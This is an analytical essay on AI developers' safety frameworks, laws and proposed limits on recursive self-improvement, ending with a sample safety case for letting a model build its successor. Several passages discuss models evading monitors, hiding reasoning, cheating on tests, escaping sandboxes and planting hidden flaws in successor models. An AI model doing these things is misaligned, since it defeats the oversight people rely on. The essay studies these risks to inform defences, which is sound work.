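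Developers would probably also have less time. Nearly seven months passed between OpenAI's first High rating for cyber and its first Critical one. If a similar move from High to Critical in research ability took seven months at the normal pace, it would take about six weeks at five times that pace. The 27 days OpenAI spent preparing Astra for release would then cover about four and a half months of normal progress.

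OpenAI did show that it would accept real setbacks. In August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it has since described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. A pause triggered by self-improvement would be harder to accept, because OpenAI would be giving up what made its research faster than its rivals'.

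Other companies didn't join OpenAI's two-week pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but he expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. That market pressure was about to grow because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

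### What if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI's framework has an exception for competition. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

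OpenAI's reason for this exception is that a rival's model could raise the risk for everyone and reduce the effect of OpenAI's own safeguards. A news report from the time, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), described the change as a sign of growing pressure to deploy models quickly. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards, not by a rival's behaviour, so the release didn't test this exception.

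The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival still allows large cuts. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 9, a second company at 8 and a third at 5. If the first two had the same exception, both could drop to 6 by citing the third. If the third then fell to 3, they could drop to 4. Both would still have stronger safeguards than the third company, and the only other limit would be that each had to judge that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

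For biological weapons, that judgement could sometimes be right. If anyone can download a rival's model that helps people make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help prevents less harm. This reasoning doesn't carry over to self-improvement. If one company is letting AI design its successors without adequate control, a second company doing the same creates another chance to lose control. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what a rival was doing with a model used only inside that company. If OpenAI applies the exception honestly, it should almost never cover self-improvement, and OpenAI could exclude that category in its rewrite.

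Google's wording is looser in one respect, because Google only has to match other companies' security, while OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival. Google's reason is that thieves could steal a similar model elsewhere. That is a fair argument about security, but it wouldn't justify relaxing control over a misaligned research model, because that model could sabotage Google's next one regardless of how well other companies protect theirs.

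### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which GovAI found in a footnote, though many people missed it. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any case where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have lobbied the American government to act.

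Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards for future models and could lower them if its competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. The two policies might lead to the same outcome in a race where nobody else is careful. But Anthropic would previously have had to justify going ahead, and now it has to establish that a condition for stopping applies.

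Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which careless developers set the pace while careful ones pause, "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic could have been more cautious by keeping its promise and publishing the evidence if the situation did arise, which its exception already allowed.

According to GovAI, a reason for not relying on the exception is that Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Anthropic also had a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because the old policy imposed such demanding requirements once it did. Its announcement in November offers some support for this argument, since Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research only after that threshold no longer carried a general duty to pause. However, Anthropic was also about to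 sell shares and had to warn investors about its risks, which may also explain the announcement. OpenAI, meanwhile, announced that Astra might be Critical even though that rating came with a halt clause, so demanding requirements don't always stop a company from disclosing that it may have crossed a threshold.

The strongest criticism is that a report can't replace a pause as a warning to the world. If Anthropic stopped training because it thought the risk was unacceptable, governments and competitors would probably take notice. GovAI doubts they would react the same way if Anthropic reached that conclusion in a Risk Report but justified the release anyway. Still, its researchers had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which limits how much they think was lost. They also report that some people now trust Anthropic's promises less, because it had let them believe that the old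 one was firm.

The competitor appendix wouldn't clearly have required Anthropic to stop in November. Its two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models and depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may not have. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay its work to match the safeguard.

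Outside these cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. According to InfoCom, it has since delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it describes as independent of any safety incidents. So Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it to, but nobody can count on it to do so again because the choice is voluntary.

### How outsiders grade the companies

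The French nonprofit SaferAI produced the most detailed grading of the frameworks (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so much of what SaferAI looked for was missing from every framework. One of the most common gaps was the lack of clear capability thresholds for pausing development.

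This grading predates Google's current framework and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. It also measures what companies wrote, so it couldn't have been used to predict that OpenAI's staff would take two and a half hours to stop a training run. A framework could score well for specifying a 30-minute response even if the company missed that target the first time it had to respond.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* includes more evidence about conduct. For its winter 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and current harms. A panel of independent experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. None scored above a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI at or above human level.

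The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and letter grades depend heavily on who is on the panel. But SaferAI used a different method and also found the best companies far below what it considered adequate. Neither assessment specifically covers a fast transition, so a company could improve its marks by publishing more about misuse and still have no plan for an acceleration in AI research.

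### What the law enforces

If no company can safely stop alone, the obvious remedy is a law that applies to all of them. GovAI argues that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. Existing laws mostly require companies to write down their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than any other American rule on the internal use of models. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

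The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. It doesn't name AI research automation as a danger. A company whose research had sped up tenfold wouldn't have caused a catastrophe by this definition, though it might be much closer to causing one. Quarterly summaries would also be too infrequent at that pace, since each would cover two and a half years of normal progress.

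A company also chooses which document counts as its framework under SB 53. The one OpenAI chose leaves out the halt clause for self-improvement. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework". The promises that matter most for a fast transition may therefore have little direct legal force. California can still penalise a company for materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which gives the voluntary documents some indirect legal force.

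The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A $1 million fine wouldn't persuade a leading developer to halt its research, although the publicity and a formal investigation might.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during the events of 2026.

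The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could help check whether a company keeps its promises, but none of these measures sets a level of research automation at which a company has to stop.

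The European Union's rules come closest to covering a fast transition. Its AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for serious risks. It also covers loss of control and requires risk assessment both during development and after release. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing and using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they did not, they would have to stop, even if a rival continued.

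Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, large enough to affect its decisions. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code doesn't limit the pace of research. The Act's reach is also less clear if a company keeps its best model in-house and never offers it in Europe, as a developer might during a fast transition.

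## What limits on the speed of development have been proposed?

None of these laws limits how quickly a company may improve its models. In late November 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed such limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a compulsory wait before a new model helps build its successor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a shared limit based on how well the underlying models predict text. Other proposals would cap computing power, halt development at a fixed point or ban superintelligence.

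### Waiting periods

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep self-improvement from running out of control and give people time to study each model.

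*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each of its own models that "advances the frontier". Amodei, the CEO, wrote that the wait might get longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

Suppose building a model took no time at all, so that the wait was the only delay. A chain in which each model builds the next could then have about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. How much progress this allows depends on the size of each generation. OpenAI's example of a generation, the step from o1 to o3, implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. With that as the unit, the waits allow the following:

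| Wait | Most generations a year | Pace if each step is as large as o1 to o3 | Pace if each step is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 10 times that of 2024 | 20 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.3 times | 4.7 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |

A 14-day wait would therefore allow twice the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI calls Critical. The longer waits limit the speed of development only if each new model is a small improvement on the last, and a waiting period doesn't ensure that. It might even encourage larger improvements, because a company that must wait 90 days for every new model has a reason to save up its improvements and put them all into one.

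The waits are more effective because building each generation also takes time. If OpenAI produced a generation every four weeks and then had to wait 14 days after each, it would slow from 5 times its 2024 pace to 3.3 times. A 60-day wait would slow it to 1.6 times.

These figures are based on research stopping during the wait, but the previous model can continue it. Suppose Heron's successor does research twice as fast as Heron and could build the next model in four weeks. Heron could do the same work in eight weeks, so it would finish just before a 60-day wait ended. The wait would therefore delay the next model by four weeks, less than half of the 60 days.

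On 4 December, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted would have had very little effect on the company's research that autumn, since each model could probably have been used in it well before the next one arrived. Under the 90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require, the August model couldn't have been used until November, which would have changed the research a lot.

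According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take about four waits of 90 days or 26 waits of 14 days. If superintelligence is only three generations away, waits of either length would total less than a year unless an agency extended them.

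A better rule would tie the wait to the size of the improvement. Larkfield's models normally gain one point a month on a capability index. If Larkfield had to wait 15 days for each point a new model gained, it could never exceed twice its normal pace, whether it trained one large model or ten small ones. This would also avoid arguments about whether a model is "much more capable" than the last. The rule would have to cover release as well, because otherwise a rival could use the new model to improve its own AI while the developer was still waiting.

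### The exemption for safety work

There is a good argument for the exemption. During a 90-day wait, safety researchers would use the best model while capabilities researchers used an older one, so safety research could gain on capabilities research. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the two to speed up at about the same rate if developers do nothing special.

But some work is both safety and capabilities research. Using a model to find faulty training environments might prevent its successor from learning to cheat, but it would probably also make the successor more capable. If a company could call this safety work, much of its ordinary research could continue during the wait.

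The exemption also lets the newest and least familiar model do some of the company's most sensitive work. A misaligned model could do more damage by writing the next model's safety tests than by speeding up the next model's training code. Congress could keep most of the benefit by exempting evaluation and monitoring of existing models, while barring a waiting model from working on the next model's code, data or training environments.

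### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a post for OpenAI on 22 November, he proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually report its logarithm, which is also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

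Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give p = 1 and a loss of 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published figures correspond to these probabilities:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
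| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Although the differences look small, Pachocki says that new abilities appeared as the loss fell and that nobody could predict which ones. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, with a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also thinks progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to be fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

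OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.7 would take roughly three years at the older rate and five or six months at the newer one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

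Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay above it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The industry would then set further limits in the same way. He doesn't specify a loss for the first limit, and the 0.68–0.7 range is his forecast of where new abilities will appear.

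This approach avoids some of the problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's current thresholds. A developer can measure the loss when pretraining ends, before anyone uses the model for research, and doesn't have to work out how much of the improvement AI caused. Because a limit on loss applies to the model itself, a company can't get around it by taking larger steps, as it could with a waiting period.

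### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Pachocki acknowledges that developers differ in the data they train and test on. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which rivals can't use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so only the first would comply with a limit of 0.9.

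A fairly easy fix for this example is to divide the total loss by the number of characters. Choosing the text is harder, because a model could be excellent at predicting code and ordinary at predicting biology papers. Still, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared dataset without much difficulty.

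OpenAI's trend could also contain errors. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes it has little held-out data.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable however clever the reader is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4. Pachocki expects smaller reductions near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence. Limits at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence, so the intervals would have to shrink as loss falls.

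### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that a lot of progress happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

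| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

A limit based on loss alone faces a strong objection. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for developers to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher with further training. That researcher could then probably help build still smarter AI, so a fast transition could at least begin without anyone breaking the limit.

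Kaplan also warns that developers would find ways to manipulate the loss once it became a target. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model built never to write the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to Z even when it came next, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer could hide an ability more subtly, or train its model to predict several tokens at once and argue that the usual measure no longer applied. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to recover hidden abilities.

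Finally, a limit on pretraining might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan cites recent misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, a large one, where lower is better. This is weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. Kaplan acknowledges that the models' awareness of being tested complicates the comparison, and a larger model may just be better at noticing a test.

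Pachocki has a better answer on monitoring. Kaplan concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when asked to. Limiting pretraining is sensible if the main goal is to stop AI from becoming too hard to monitor, even though such a limit doesn't cover other kinds of progress. Kaplan thinks monitoring can still catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if the monitoring models improve along with the models they monitor.

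Kaplan would combine several measures:

- capability benchmarks that models take after all their training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a delay before a new frontier model helps to develop its successor

Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", which brings the two men's positions closer. A system that combined their measures would catch o3, which a loss limit missed, but it would need a rule for cases where only some measures cross their limits. If a company could proceed whenever one measure looked safe, adding measures would weaken the limit. The company should have to stop when any measure crosses its limit, and then explain to an outside reviewer why it should be allowed to continue.

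### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal, though they prefer others. After gaming, they worry most about overhang, the progress a company accumulates but doesn't use. Suppose Larkfield stops at a loss limit for a year while its researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the limit rises, Larkfield could use a year's worth of discoveries in its next model and return almost to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the discoveries and use them sooner.

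Waiting periods have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a company can save up ideas while its best model is on hold. Larsen and colleagues respond that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the extra time before it. That seems right, because a year in which people can study Heron and build better monitoring is valuable even if Heron's successor is a bigger step as a result. The year would be much less valuable if Larkfield's safety researchers made no progress, so a limit should rise only when safety work reaches its milestone, rather than on a fixed date, and it should also rise gradually.

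### Limits on computing power

A simpler proposal is to limit the computing power used in each training run. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a limit would be enough. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic now recommends 10^25, though McCandlish also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Amodei similarly prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but his essay gives no values for those thresholds.

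California may adopt a limit that targets self-improvement more directly. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to AI that does AI research. The recommendations aren't law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

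The cap would target the right activity, but a fixed cap would weaken every year. In Forethought's model, the loop speeds up because better software lets the same chips do more research. If the chips under the cap could do three times as much AI research after a year, the state would have to lower the cap by two thirds to hold the effort steady. California would also have to decide whether the cap covers only the chips that run the AI researchers or also the chips that run their experiments. If it covered only the first group, a company could give its permitted AI researchers a huge number of chips for experiments.

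### Halting at a fixed point

A developer could instead promise to stop once its AI reached a set level, such as a 50% time horizon of two months. The LessWrong critic of OpenAI's red line prefers a time-horizon limit because it gives people a number to check. Such a limit is also easy to explain, and a model that can do two months of research alone is plausibly close to running a research programme.

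A two-month time horizon is roughly 350 working hours, but METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are 11.3, 71 and 270 hours, depending on how the model's cheating is treated. If horizons double every four months, reaching 350 hours would take about 20 months from the lowest estimate, nine months from the middle one and about six weeks from the highest. Until someone builds enough tasks that take people weeks, a two-month limit is too uncertain to be the only thing that triggers a halt.

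The rate of acceleration could also trigger a halt. Anthropic's existing threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, could serve as the limit. If crossing it had required a halt, the company would have had to stop by 10 November. Such a limit addresses speed directly, whereas a time horizon measures only how capable the models are.

But a company that halts is no longer above the limit, so a rule that said only "stop when progress doubles" would let it restart the next day. The rule also needs a condition for restarting, such as an outside reviewer's agreement that the safeguards work. Alternatively, it could let a company continue at no more than its normal pace, which would be less disruptive but harder to enforce. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz says the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak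 doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

I would combine the two triggers, because the time horizon covers a company that has built a dangerous model slowly, and the rate of acceleration covers a company that is improving its models too fast to test them properly.

### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". The article also cites safety experts who think Amodei's limits would not stop the most dangerous advances.

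The experts have a point that a 90-day wait slows the approach to superintelligence without ruling it out, since the company may proceed once the wait is over. Amodei's separate capability thresholds could stop the company for longer, depending on how strictly an agency set them. A ban sets an end point for development, which neither the companies' frameworks nor Amodei's waits do. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people would also set an end point, though it could move.

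A ban still needs a way to recognise the banned system before it exists. "More capable than humans" is too broad, because existing models already exceed people at many tasks. "Too powerful to control" is closer to what matters, but a company might discover that it couldn't control a model only after training it. In a fast transition, a company could go from a legal model to an illegal one within weeks. A workable ban would therefore have to prohibit something earlier and easier to observe, such as letting AI develop its successors without people approving each step. That ban would start to resemble Amodei's speed limit, except that no waiting period would make the activity legal.

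Amodei rejects a general pause or halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, expects the technology to bring large benefits, and believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. None of these is a strong argument against a narrow ban on AI that nobody can control, since Amodei himself calls full recursive self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company. Politics is a bigger obstacle to such a ban. Wiblin expects that strong federal rules would have to overcome a presidential veto, and Congress doesn't yet have the votes for that.

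### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed down without a law requiring it to. It was due to begin pretraining its next models in November but has put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wants the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are now moving, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

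Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It probably is substantial commercially, but it would slow self-improvement only modestly. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR measured, Anthropic would normally make about 11 weeks' worth of progress in six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

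Kaplan's objection to loss limits applies here too. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, but it can keep improving existing base models through reinforcement learning. Its November internal model was already a marked advance on Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This may matter more for a fast transition, because it limits which AI can help with research now.

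The move of senior staff is the most encouraging part. A company that only waits will face the same problem six weeks later, but one that puts more than 100 extra people on safety may be better prepared.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out everyone else. He also thinks Amodei has given too little attention to who would control the regulators.

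Amodei's proposal partly addresses the complaint about start-ups, since it would apply only to frontier companies. A waiting period would also burden the leader more than a company that is still catching up. The objection is stronger for a shared capability limit. If regulators barred models with a loss below 0.7 just after OpenAI had trained one at 0.69, and let OpenAI keep using it, no rival could legally catch up. To prevent this, the limit should apply to the use of existing models as well as to new training runs.

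Le Pogam's worry about regulators is harder to dismiss, because an agency that can extend a wait indefinitely could favour one company or demand something in return. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting courts review long extensions. The risk is a weak reason to let the companies decide alone, since they have an even more direct interest in the outcome.

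Voluntary limits do not restrain a rival that declines to join. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because, he says, one company breaking them could endanger the public. He also thinks some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so companies may not always be able to agree among themselves to slow down.

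### What if China doesn't slow down?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that this limits how far the United States can slow down. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as arguing that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how long American AI development could slow before China caught up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release date. The true lead may be about two months longer, because American companies keep their best models internal for longer before releasing them. On a simple calculation, if American progress fell to half its normal pace and Chinese progress didn't change, China would close a seven-month gap in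 14 months.

However, Chinese progress would probably change. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. They also benefit from published ideas and from training data that gets cheaper with time. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. As Chinese developers got closer to the American frontier, they would have less to copy and would have to do more of their own research, with far fewer chips.

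The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If each noticeable step in ability requires four times as much computing power, the American advantage equals two steps, and a company that gave up half of its computing power would lose only half a step. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

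I find this persuasive for a moderate slowdown, though the estimate of how much distillation helps relies on scarce data, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. China appears to be closest to the United States in coding by AI agents, the ability most useful for self-improvement. If a Chinese company started a self-sustaining loop during an American slowdown, an average lead of seven months could disappear much faster than in the simple calculation.

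None of this makes a six-week delay or a few 90-day waits reckless. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A ban lasting years, however, would almost certainly need an agreement with China or some other way to stop Chinese developers.

Qian doubts that any lead will ever feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. One way to extend the lead is to speed up American AI through recursive self-improvement, but that would create the danger that the lead was supposed to give people time to avoid. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the required lead in advance. For example, waiting periods could apply while independent estimates put the American lead above four months, with a review whenever it fell below that.

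## Who should check, and what should a developer have to show?

Waiting periods, loss limits and most other proposed limits eventually let a developer continue. Someone then has to decide whether continuing is safe, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence. For this decision, OpenAI prefers a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Ideally, it would have every developer write one before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

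### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment.

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into steps and gives evidence for each one. A good case also lists in advance the findings that would defeat it. The main difference from a capability threshold is that the developer bears the burden of proof. It has to stop until it can show that continuing is safe, instead of carrying on until a test shows that its model is dangerous, so an inconclusive test counts against continuing.

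OpenAI applied this burden of proof in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI was right to seek this evidence before the largest run, although small runs are weak evidence about any behaviour that appears only in large ones.

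Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents. Its Control Room, which can cut off a model's output, refuses all requests if it breaks down, so a fault stops research instead of leaving it unsupervised. But approving one job at a time isn't enough to prevent a fast transition. Ten thousand jobs could each be well contained and together cut the time to the next generation of models from 20 weeks to four. OpenAI would also need a safety case for its research programme as a whole.

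### A case for letting a model help build its successor

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, wants its model Heron to write training code and design experiments for Heron's successor. Larkfield's claim is that doing this for one generation, under specified controls, doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
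|---|---|---|
| Heron can't act outside its research environment | Staff and other models attack the environment and fail to get out | One escape |
| Reviewers and monitors would catch Heron tampering with its work | They catch nearly all the flaws that testers plant | An outside tester gets a serious flaw past them |
| Any flaw they miss won't make the successor unsafe (the hardest step to support) | Audits of the successor, and comparisons with a model built without Heron | Dangerous behaviour that nobody can explain |
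| Staff can finish testing the successor before it joins the research | Records of how long testing takes | The successor is ready to do research before the tests are complete |
| People will stop the work if any step fails | Unannounced drills | A drill in which they hesitate too long |

The hardest step concerns undiscovered flaws in a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of the flaws that testers plant. If Heron added ten similar flaws, reviewers would almost certainly catch at least one, which would be enough to defeat the case. But Heron might need only one flaw, and testers can only plant the kinds they have thought of. If reviewers would catch only 30% of flaws of a more unusual kind, a single attempt would succeed 70% of the time.

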